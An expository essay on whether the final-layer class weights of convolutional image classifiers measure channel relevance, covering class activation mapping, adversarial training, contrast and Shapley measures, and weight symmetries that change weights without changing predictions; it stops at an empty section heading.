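# Reading Channel Relevance from the Final-Layer Weights of a Convolutional Network

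## From channel averages to class scores

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and car. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that pass small learned filters over the image. In a large share of these networks, the last convolutional layer produces a few hundred or a few thousand maps, each showing where in the image one learned detector responded. The network averages each map to a single number, and one linear layer turns these numbers into class scores. Each class therefore has exactly one weight for each detector, and researchers often take that weight as the detector's relevance to the class.

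Reading a channel's relevance from the final-layer weights is appealing because the weights are stored in the trained network's file and can be read without running any images. Whether this shortcut works depends on what "relevance" means and on how training produced the weights. This matters in practice because some researchers have used these weights to explain why certain networks hold up better than others when an attacker tampers with the image.

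### Inside the last layers

A convolution slides a filter, which is a small block of learned numbers, across its input. At each position the network multiplies the filter with the patch beneath it, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write this operation together with the step that usually follows it. In slightly changed notation:

$$f_k(x,y) = \max(v_k^\top p_{xy},\, 0)$$

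Here $p_{xy}$ is the patch centred at position $(x,y)$ and $v_k$ is the $k$-th filter. The full grid of responses $f_k$ is called a channel, or sometimes a feature map or unit. A layer has many filters, each producing one channel. Every filter in the next layer takes all these channels as input, so later filters respond to combinations of the patterns that earlier ones detect.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, takes the maximum of its input and zero, so it keeps positive responses unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A channel has no negative values immediately after a ReLU, so its average cannot be negative either.

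One example is the residual network, or ResNet, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced. Its distinguishing feature is a shortcut that adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The ReLU comes after the addition, so the final maps contain no negative values. The grid gets coarser and the number of channels grows from stage to stage, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last stage works on a grid of 7 by 7, with 512 channels in ResNet-18, the version with 18 layers, and 2,048 in ResNet-50.

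Global average pooling then replaces each map with its mean. With $N$ positions in the grid (49 in a ResNet), the pooled activation of channel $k$ is

$$F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y).$$

All information about position disappears in this step. What remains of the image is a list of 512 or 2,048 numbers, none of them below zero. The final linear layer computes one score per class from the list:

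$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck} F_k$$

The score $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, the number $w_{ck}$ is the class weight from channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant called the bias. He and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so their ResNet-18 has 512,000 class weights and their ResNet-50 has just over two million. Finally the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one:

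$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_d \exp(S_d)}$$

Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also gets the highest probability. The last layer computes the logits from the pooled activations using only multiplication and addition. Everything hard to follow happens earlier in the network, which is why people who want to understand a network are drawn to its last layer.

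### Where the design came from

Global average pooling began as a way to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit quirks of its training images. Earlier networks put all the values from the last maps into one long list and passed it through several fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input. Lin and colleagues argued that these layers overfit and act as a black box between the maps and the classes.

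Their replacement had no final weights. The last convolutional layer of Network in Network produces one map per class, which means ten maps for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and a hundred for the related set CIFAR-100. The average of each map goes straight into the softmax. Lin and colleagues called this arrangement a structural regulariser, meaning that the architecture curbs overfitting. Their network misclassified 10.41% of CIFAR-10 test images. When they replaced the pooling with a fully connected layer, the error rose to 11.59%, or to 10.88% if they also applied dropout (randomly zeroing activations during training) before that layer.

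Network in Network also claims that, since each map belongs to one class, a reader can treat it as a picture of the network's confidence in that class at each position. This holds by construction in the paper's architecture.

That stopped holding a year later, when Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented GoogLeNet in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. GoogLeNet averages each of 1,024 channels, then puts an extra linear layer between the averages and the 1,000 classes. They added the layer so that others could refit the network to new sets of labels, called it "mostly convenience", and expected no major effect from it. They may well have been right about accuracy, but the layer makes a large difference to interpretation because every channel now feeds every class. Anyone who wants to know which channels go with "cat" has to work it out from the weights. The same is true of ResNets, which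 also end with channel averages and a linear layer.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, made an explanation method out of those weights. Class activation mapping shows where in an image the score for a class comes from, and its derivation takes two lines. Leave out the bias and put the definition of the pooled activation into the logit:

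$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_{ck}\, f_k(x,y)$$

The second step only swaps the two sums, one over channels and one over positions, which is always allowed for finite sums. But after the swap the inner sum belongs to a single position. Call it

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, f_k(x,y).$$

This is the class activation map, and the logit is its average over the grid. Stretching the map to the size of the image produces a heatmap that is bright where the image raised the class score.

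In the original derivation, Zhou and colleagues describe pooling as a spatial average, but their formula for $F_k$ sums over the positions without dividing by their number. Draelos and Carin (2020) include the division in a similar derivation in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. The missing factor scales the whole map equally, so it has no effect on the heatmap once the map is rescaled for display. It does affect the size of the weights. On a 7-by-7 grid, the sum is 49 times the average, so a weight applied to sums has to be 49 times smaller to give the same logit. The signs and rankings of the weights stay the same, but a value such as 0.3 means little unless one knows whether it multiplies a sum or an average.

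The other quirk is the bias, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because, they say, it hardly affects accuracy. A network that keeps its bias adds $b_c$ to the logit for every image, and this term can't be attributed to any channel or position.

The method attracted attention because it could locate objects without being trained on their outlines. Zhou and colleagues removed the later layers of three well-known networks, added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, global average pooling and a softmax layer, and retrained the result on ImageNet. The changes made classification somewhat less accurate, raising the share of images for which GoogLeNet's top prediction was wrong from 31.9% to 35.0%. But the altered GoogLeNet, trained only on class labels, could place boxes around objects with an error of 37.1% when allowed five predictions per image. AlexNet, an older network trained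 with boxes, had an error of 34.2% on the same test. This result made the weights considerably more credible, although critics have since questioned how much such heatmaps reveal.

Zhou and colleagues make the claim about channels almost in passing, midway through the derivation, when they write that the class weight "indicates the *importance*" of the pooled activation for the class. A few lines later they use the same word for the map $M_c$, which indicates the importance of a position. A position's importance is a sum of weights times activations, so it depends on the image, whereas a channel's importance is the weight alone and stays the same for every image.

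Later in the paper, Zhou and colleagues applied this claim by ranking the final layer's channels by their weight for a class and calling the top ones the class-specific units. For the Lakeland terrier, the important channels included detectors of dog faces and body fur. For living rooms, they included detectors of sofas, tables and fireplaces. Zhou and colleagues inferred that the network learns a kind of bag of words, with one channel per word. Their evidence is a set of pictures showing the image regions that most strongly excite the top three channels for three classes in each of two datasets. The pictures are persuasive evidence of what these channels respond to, but they don't establish whether the class depends on the channels, because Zhou and colleagues did not switch any of them off and measure the effect on the score.

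The resulting interpretation is that a large positive $w_{ck}$ means channel $k$ counts for class $c$, and a negative $w_{ck}$ means it counts against it. The ReLU gives this interpretation a sound starting point. Because $F_k$ is never negative, a channel with a positive weight can never lower the logit, and a channel with a negative weight can never raise it.

### A toy classifier

A classifier with three channels, three classes and no bias is small enough to check by hand. The table gives its class weights and the pooled activations for one image of a cat.

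| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled activation, cat image | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Weight for cat | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Weight for dog | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Weight for car | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The logits follow directly:

- cat: 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.4
- dog: 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.4
- car: −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

Softmax gives cat a probability of about 90%, and dog and car about 5% each. According to the common reading, channel A is the most relevant channel for cat, followed by B, while C counts mildly against it. A is also the most relevant channel for dog, with the same weight as for cat, while B counts against dog. Only one channel is relevant to car, and it counts against car.

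To apply class activation mapping to the same image, suppose that each channel's map has four positions. Channel A responds with 2 at the top left and zero elsewhere, which averages to 0.5. Channel B responds with 4 at the top left and 2 at the top right, an average of 1.5. Channel C responds with 0.8 at the bottom right, an average of 0.2. The map for cat is 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8 at the top left, 2 at the top right, 0 at the bottom left and −0.4 at the bottom right. These values average to 2.4, the cat logit. The map for dog is zero at the top left, although A and B both respond strongly there, because A's positive contribution and B's negative contribution cancel.

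### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The same kind of network can fail on images that look ordinary. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed bound, so that the network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would push a correctly classified image into a wrong class of their choice. In one row of examples, the altered photographs are hard to tell from the originals, but AlexNet classifies them all as an ostrich. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them still left 51% correctly classified, whereas tailored changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

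Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial examples using only a linear score. Suppose the score has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. If every input changes by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the changes push the score the same way and it rises by $\varepsilon m n$. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the total can be large. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same explanation to apply, and showed that an attack based on it reliably fools them.

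The usual bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value of every pixel by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses this bound to test ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, and *VanillaBench* (2026) uses a tighter bound of 4/255 for ImageNet. These bounds are conventions and do not mark the limit of human eyesight. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed people the attacked images that its best network misclassified, and the people misclassified many of them too.

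Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search for an adversarial example inside the bound. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point near the original image $x$ and repeat one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on an image with true label $y$. Its gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value to increase the loss. The attack moves each value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls any value outside the bound back to it. With a bound of 8 and seven steps of 2, a value could otherwise move by 14. The fast gradient sign method, used earlier by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single large step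 without a random start. PGD is a search and could miss the worst image. To see how likely that is, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, swaps the images for their attacked versions, keeps the correct labels, and updates the network on those. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

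$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker picks the change $\delta$ from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ that raises the loss most, and training picks the parameters that minimize this worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered test images after normal training. After adversarial training, it correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. Networks with little capacity, trained against the same kind of attack, ended up predicting one class for every image.

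Robustness has improved a lot since then, at least for large networks trained with extra data. The 2024 scaling study reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. A small network with plain adversarial training remains close to the 2017 level. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a PreactResNet-18, a near relative of ResNet-18, reached 46.95% under AutoAttack after training against ten-step PGD. Robust models also still have lower ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* compared robust CIFAR-10 models with normally trained networks of the same architecture, and in the directly matched pairs the normally trained networks were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points more accurate.

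Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its architecture. A normally trained ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one both end in 512 pooled activations and a table of class weights, so researchers can read channel relevance the same way in both and compare which channels an attack activates.

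## What the relevance of a channel can mean

Comparing the relevance of channels requires a definition of relevance, and researchers use the word for at least four different numbers. All four come from the same weights and activations, yet they can rank the same channels in different orders. For a channel $k$, a class $c$ and a rival class $d$, they are:

- The class weight, $w_{ck}$. How much would the logit of $c$ rise if the pooled activation of $k$ rose by one?
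- The contribution, $w_{ck}F_k$. How much did $k$ add to the logit of $c$ on this image?
- The baseline-adjusted contribution, $w_{ck}(F_k - \mu_k)$, where $\mu_k$ is the average of $F_k$ over a reference set of images. How much more did $k$ add on this image than it usually does?
- The class contrast, $(w_{ck} - w_{dk})F_k$. How much did $k$ add to the lead of $c$ over $d$?

The toy classifier from the previous section shows how much they differ. Its cat image has pooled activations of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.2. For the adjusted contributions, we assume reference-set averages of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3.

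| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weight for cat | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | |
| Contribution to cat | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| Baseline-adjusted contribution to cat | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Class contrast, cat against dog | 0 | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |

Channel A has the largest weight, but channel B ranks first on the other three measures. A's value is zero in the contrast with dog. Channel C has a negative weight for cat, but its adjusted contribution is positive. The sum of the weights has no particular meaning. The other three sums are the cat logit (2.4), the amount by which that logit exceeds its average over the reference set (1.15), and the gap between the cat and dog logits (2.8).

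### Weights and contributions

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference between a weight and a contribution with a forecast of someone's capital in ten years. The forecast is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. Each pound put into the second investment returns almost ten times as much as a pound put into the first. But if the person puts £1,000 into the first and £50 into the second, the first returns £1,050 and the second only £500. The investor would use the weights to decide where to put the next pound, and the contributions to see how much of the total came from each investment.

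The literature has no settled names for this distinction. Ancona and colleagues call the weight a local attribution, because it describes the effect of small changes around the present input, and the product a global one, because it describes the whole effect of a feature compared with a baseline. Draelos and Carin reverse the terms. They call the weights global because they are the same for every input, and the products local because each product is specific to one input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also calls the coefficients global. A reader who sees "global importance" in a paper on channels therefore has to check the formula to know which quantity is meant.

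The contribution $w_{ck}F_k$ is also exactly how much the logit falls when $F_k is set to zero and the other pooled activations are left unchanged. Because the logit is a plain sum of terms, removing other pooled activations as well doesn't change the effect of removing $F_k$. In a deep network, the effect of removing an input usually depends on what else is removed, as Ancona and colleagues illustrate by covering parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes.

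A ranking by contribution depends on the activations, unlike a ranking by weight, which is the same for every image. In the toy classifier, A contributes more to cat than B does only when $F_A$ is more than half of $F_B$. On the cat image, $F_A$ is a third of $F_B$, so B contributes more. On an image with the reference averages, it is two thirds, so A contributes more, by 0.8 to 0.6. A channel with zero activation on an image contributes nothing, however large its weight. The two rankings are sure to agree only if the activations differ less between channels than the weights do, or if the channels with large weights also respond strongly. The architecture guarantees neither condition, and the size of a channel's weight also depends on the units in which the channel is measured.

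### Baselines and rival classes

A channel's contribution is its effect on the logit relative to zero activation. This baseline is natural for a detector that is usually off, but less so for a channel that responds at about the same level to every photograph, since that channel adds a large and nearly constant amount to the logit whether the image shows a cat or a lorry. Subtracting the channel's average contribution removes this constant part. In the toy classifier, channel C lowers the cat logit by 0.1 on this image but by 0.15 on average, so subtracting the average changes its value from −0.1 to +0.05.

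The drawback is that the adjusted contribution depends on the reference set. If the set contains all the training images, the adjusted contribution describes how this image differs from photographs in general. If the set contains only cats, the adjusted contribution describes how this cat differs from other cats, and a channel that responds equally to all cats gets zero.

The class contrast compares a channel's effect on one class's logit with its effect on a rival's. A classifier chooses the class with the highest logit, so a channel that raises two logits equally can't affect the choice between them. Channel A has the same weight for cat and dog, so it is useless for telling them apart. The result also depends on which class is the rival. When the rival is car, A and B each add 1.5 to cat's lead. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes this kind of explanation as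 an answer to "Why P, rather than Q?", as opposed to "Why P?".

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters for classes that look alike. The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, for example, are blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Their class weights are similar, so the heatmaps for the two species on one photograph of a grosbeak are nearly identical and cover the blue body. Finer-CAM replaces the weight $w_{ck}$ with $w_{ck} - \gamma w_{dk}$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the ordinary weight, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the full contrast. The default of 0.6 would give channel A a weight of 0.8 for cat against dog and channel B a weight of 1.6.

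To test the method, Zhang and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels that each heatmap marked as most important, then measured how much more the network's confidence fell for the true class than for the most similar class. On the Birds-525 dataset, this difference rose from 0.174 with the ordinary heatmap to 0.192 with the contrast. The gain is modest, and the measure favours the contrast by design because it also compares two classes. On a more common deletion test, which tracks only the target class, the score hardly changed (0.079 against 0.076, where lower is better). This is what one would expect if the contrast and the weight are both correct but describe different things.

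### When the weight is the gradient

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. For the logit of a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer,

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F_k} = w_{ck}.$$

This equality is exact for every image and for changes of any size. It requires that the linear layer come directly after the pooling and that the output be a logit.

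#### Probabilities

Suppose that one asks about the probability of cat instead of its logit. Raising a channel changes all the logits, and softmax divides by a sum over all of them, so the weights of every class enter the answer. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) gives the gradient of a softmax output. Applied to pooled activations, it is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial F_k} = P_c\Big(w_{ck} - \sum_j P_j w_{jk}\Big).$$

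The sum is the average weight of channel $k$ over all classes, with each class counted according to its current probability. A channel raises the probability of cat only if its weight for cat is above this average, so a positive weight is not enough. Since the probabilities add up to one, the same formula can also take the form

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial F_k} = P_c\sum_{j} P_j\,(w_{ck} - w_{jk}),$$

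which is a blend of the differences between class weights that appear in the class contrast. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives the equivalent result for heatmaps. The likeliest rivals count most in the blend.

On the toy cat image, the gradients of the cat probability are about 0.13 for A, 0.14 for B and −0.07 for C. B's gradient is slightly larger than A's, although its weight is half as large. On a different image, where A responds with 2 and the other channels with 0, cat and dog tie at almost 50% each. The gradient is then about 0.002 for A and 0.5 for B. The weights are the same, but A's gradient is close to zero because raising A would increase the scores of both classes by about the same amount.

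Researchers dispute which target is better. Cai shows a photograph of a cat and a dog on which the heatmap for the logit of "tiger cat" also highlights the dog, a boxer, while the heatmap for the probability does not. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) likewise finds that working back from the softmax output gives a weighted contrastive explanation, but notes that all the results it examined were measured with the class probability. The probability also has a serious weakness, because when $P_c$ is close to one, the other classes have probabilities close to zero and every gradient vanishes. In Cai's example, a ResNet-18 recognises an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, but the probability heatmap fails to highlight the animal. To fix this, Cai adds the logit to the logarithm of the probability and takes the gradient of the sum.

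#### A hidden layer after the pooling

The other condition fails when a network has a hidden layer with a ReLU between the pooled activations and the logits. No single weight then connects a channel to a class. (Two linear layers with nothing between them are harmless, because they multiply out into one.)

Measures of relevance that coincide in the linear case can differ once there is a single hidden unit, so it matters which one a researcher computes. Suppose that channel A affects the cat logit only through the term $3\max(F_A - 1, 0)$. When $F_A$ is 0.5, the unit is off and the gradient is 0. When $F_A$ is 2, the unit is on and the gradient is 3. The product of gradient and activation is then 6, but the term adds only 3 to the logit, so setting the channel to zero would lower the logit by 3.

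Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, extended class activation mapping to such networks by using a gradient in place of the missing weight. Their method takes the gradient of the logit with respect to the channel's response at each of the $N$ positions and averages the results:

$$\alpha_{ck} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}$$

Grad-CAM describes its channel weight $\alpha_{ck}$, the average gradient over positions, as a partial linearization of the later layers, meaning a linear approximation of them that holds near the present image. If the later layers consist only of average pooling and a linear layer, no approximation is needed. Each position enters the pooled activation with a factor of $1/N$, so every gradient equals $w_{ck}/N$, and so does $\alpha_{ck}$. The factor $1/N$ is the same for all channels and doesn't change the rescaled heatmap.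 In any other network, $\alpha_{ck}$ can change from image to image.

Draelos and Carin point out that Grad-CAM's averaging can also mislead. Suppose a network has no pooling and its final layer has a separate weight for each position, with weights of 3 and −1 for one channel at two positions. If the channel responds with 2 at the second position only, it lowers the logit by 2. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and marks that position as evidence for the class. Draelos and Carin's method, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying gradient and activation at each position before adding up the channels. It reproduces the score exactly for a network that ends in one fully connected layer. With several such layers, neither method is guaranteed to do so.

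### Shapley values

The baseline-adjusted contribution follows from the Shapley value, a general rule for dividing credit. In cooperative game theory, this rule divides a team's earnings among its players. If the players join one at a time, each player's share is the rise in earnings when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining.

Here the channels are the players and the logit is the earnings. A channel that has joined takes its actual value on the image, while an absent channel takes values drawn from its distribution over the reference set. With a set $T$ of channels present, the expected logit is

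$$v(T) = b_c + \sum_{k \in T} w_{ck}F_k + \sum_{k \notin T} w_{ck}\mu_k.$$

When channel $k$ joins, one term changes from $w_{ck}\mu_k$ to $w_{ck}F_k$, so

$$v(T \cup \{k\}) - v(T) = w_{ck}(F_k - \mu_k).$$

The gain from adding a channel doesn't depend on which channels are already present. Averaging it over all orders therefore doesn't change it, and the channel's Shapley value is its baseline-adjusted contribution. In the toy classifier, the expected cat logit is 1.25 with all channels absent. If the channels are added in the order A, B, C, it rises to 1.45, 2.35 and 2.40. In the reverse order, it rises to 1.30, 2.20 and 2.40. In both orders, A adds 0.2, B adds 0.9 and C adds 0.05.

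This result depends on how we fill in the absent channels. The derivation above uses the interventional version, which draws them from their overall distribution, regardless of the values of the channels present. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that for a linear model this amounts to setting the feature to its average and measuring the change in output. The observational version draws the absent channels from cases where the channels present have the same values. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the same formula for the observational version, but only when features are independent. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) shows that the interventional version gives the formula in general.

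The choice matters because channels in a trained network are rarely independent. Channel B has a weight of zero for car, so the interventional version gives it no credit for the car logit. The observational version may give it some, because the value of B can carry information about the value of A, which has a nonzero weight for car. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states more generally that only the interventional version ensures that a feature which never changes the output gets a value of zero. The interventional version is therefore the better choice for describing the final layer itself.

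Other choices of players, or of how to represent an absent channel, lead to other Shapley values. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) also treats channels as players but represents an absent channel by zeros. With pooling and one linear layer, the Shapley value is then the plain contribution $w_{ck}F_k$. Cai treats grid positions as the players, so the Shapley values assign credit to places in the image and equal the class activation map up to a constant factor.

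*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives separate Shapley values for log-odds, probabilities and decisions from the same model. The simple formula holds for the additive score but not for the probability. In the toy classifier, with absent channels held at their averages, B raises the probability of cat by 24.8 percentage points if it is added first and by 23.1 if it is added last.

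### Definitions in published work

All the contributions so far belong to one image. To describe a class, researchers average them, and the choice of images again affects the ranking. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, average each pooled activation over the training images that a network assigns to the class, then multiply the average by the class weight. They call the product the neural feature importance:

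$$IV_{ck} = w_{ck}\,\bar F_k^{(c)}$$

Here $\bar F_k^{(c)}$ is the average of $F_k$ over images with predicted class $c$. Singla and Feizi used this score on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to select five of its 2,048 channels per class for people to inspect. An earlier method had selected channels by how informative they were about the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi rejected that criterion because a network can classify every image correctly by relying on something irrelevant, such as the background, and the channel responsible would then give no information about mistakes.

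*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) also multiplies weights by average activations, but averages over the whole training set, regardless of class. To recognise images that belong to none of the network's classes, it keeps the final-layer weights with the largest average contributions and sets the rest to zero. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, with the threshold set to accept 95% of images from the network's classes, the share of other images wrongly accepted fell from 58.4% to 34.8%.

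The two averages can disagree about which channel matters most. Suppose that the toy cat image is typical of cats and that the reference set is the whole training set. For cat, Singla and Feizi's definition then gives 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, while Sun and Li's gives 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the baseline-adjusted contributions, 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. A channel that responds strongly to everything scores high on both averages, and the subtraction shows whether it responds to cats in particular.

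Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, define relevance as a gradient, for a method that suppresses some channels in order to make networks more robust. Their definition adds a small number $\delta_k$ to channel $k$ at every position and takes the gradient of the sum of the $K$ highest logits:

$$g_k = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_k}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top }K} S_c$$

A channel is positively relevant if $g_k$ is above zero and negatively relevant if $g_k$ is zero or below. During training, the true class replaces the top prediction. To avoid unstable higher-order gradients, Yan and colleagues compute these logits with a small auxiliary classifier, attached to the layer and trained alongside the main network, so strictly speaking $g_k$ describes that classifier.

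Adding $\delta_k$ at every position raises the channel's average by $\delta_k$. In a network with pooling and one linear layer, $g_k$ is therefore the sum of the class weights $w_{ck}$ over the top $K$ classes, without Grad-CAM's factor of $1/N$. With $K = 1$, $g_k$ is the top class's weight for channel $k$. Yan and colleagues appeal to their definition when they read the final-layer weights of a ResNet-18 as the relevance of its channels to one class. Their method, however, uses $K \geq 2$. They argue that because similar classes such as cat and dog share features, summing several logits still picks out useful channels when the top prediction is wrong.

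Finer-CAM starts from the same observation about similar classes but subtracts their weights instead of adding them. This difference matters in the toy classifier, whose top two classes on the cat image are cat and dog. Their weights sum to 4 for channel A and 0 for channels B and C. Under the definition with $K = 2$, B therefore counts as negatively relevant, although its weight for cat is positive and it accounts for cat's entire lead over dog.

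## Why the same classifier can have different weights

All four measures of relevance take the class weights as given, but a classifier's predictions do not determine its weights. Two networks can assign the same probability to every class on every possible image and still differ in which channel has the largest weight for cat. There are three ways to turn one such network into another: rescale a channel, shift the weights of all classes together, or add a constant to a channel.

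### Rescaling a channel

Multiply channel $k$ by a positive number $a$ and divide its weight for every class by $a$. Each contribution stays the same,

$$\frac{w_{ck}}{a}\,(aF_k) = w_{ck}F_k,$$

and so do the logits and the probabilities. If channel A in the toy classifier is ten times larger, its pooled activation on the cat image rises from 0.5 to 5 and its cat weight drops from 2 to 0.2. A still contributes 1.0 to the cat logit, but its weight is now below B's weight of 1. A class weight is a rate per unit of activation, and channels have no natural unit, so comparing the weights of two channels is like comparing a price per gram with a price per kilogram.

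A real network needs no new parts for this change. Since $\max(10z, 0) = 10\max(z, 0)$, multiplying a channel's filter and bias by ten also multiplies its ReLU output by ten in a network without shortcuts. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) lists this change among the symmetries of neural networks, which are parameter changes that leave the training loss the same. The factor must be positive because a negative one would reverse the signal's sign, and the ReLU would then zero the wrong half. Rescaling can therefore change how the channels rank by weight, but it can't make a positive weight negative.

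A ResNet needs more adjustments, because several blocks write to the same channel and read from it. Each convolution is also followed by batch normalisation, which standardises a channel over the current batch of images, then multiplies it by one learned number and adds another. Multiplying the filter by ten has no effect here, since the standardisation cancels it, so the two learned numbers have to change instead. The last stage of the usual ResNet-18 has two blocks, and making one of its final channels ten times larger takes four adjustments:

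- In both blocks, multiply by ten the two learned numbers that the last batch normalisation holds for this channel.
- Do the same in the shortcut around the first block, which has its own convolution and batch normalisation because the number of channels changes there.
- In the first convolution of the second block, divide by ten the weights that read this channel.
- Divide the channel's class weights by ten.

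The probabilities and the values in every other channel stay the same. The last stage of ResNet-50 has a third block, which must be changed in the same way as the second.

### Shifting every class

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding $t$ to every logit multiplies each exponential by $e^t$, and this factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + t}}{\sum_d e^{S_d + t}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_d e^{S_d}}$$

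The amount $t$ may differ from image to image, as long as it is the same for all classes. So we can add the same number $u_k$ to channel $k$'s weight for every class. Each logit then changes by $u_kF_k$, and no probability changes.

In the toy classifier, adding −3 to A's weights changes them from 2, 2 and −1 (for cat, dog and car) to −1, −1 and −4. The logits on the cat image drop from 2.4, −0.4 and −0.5 to 0.9, −1.9 and −2.0, but the probabilities are still about 90%, 5% and 5%. A changes from positively to negatively relevant for cat, and its contribution falls from +1.0 to −0.5. Adding 2 to all nine original weights would make every channel positively relevant to every class.

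This is a more serious problem for the common reading than rescaling is, because it affects the signs of the weights. Methods that sort channels by the sign of a logit gradient, such as CIFS, have the same ambiguity.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make the general version of this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily while leaving the loss and its gradients unchanged. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrate the effect on a trained network in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They added a common term to the network's logits, which moved the Grad-CAM heatmaps to a corner of the image without changing any predictions.

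In a companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas argue that treating the logits as the network's real output, and the probabilities as just a convenient display, would call for a training loss with targets for the logits themselves. The usual loss instead compares the probabilities with the labels. I think they are right about training, but their preference for probabilities doesn't hold for every explanation method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that class activation methods did better when explaining probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits.

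### Offsets and what survives

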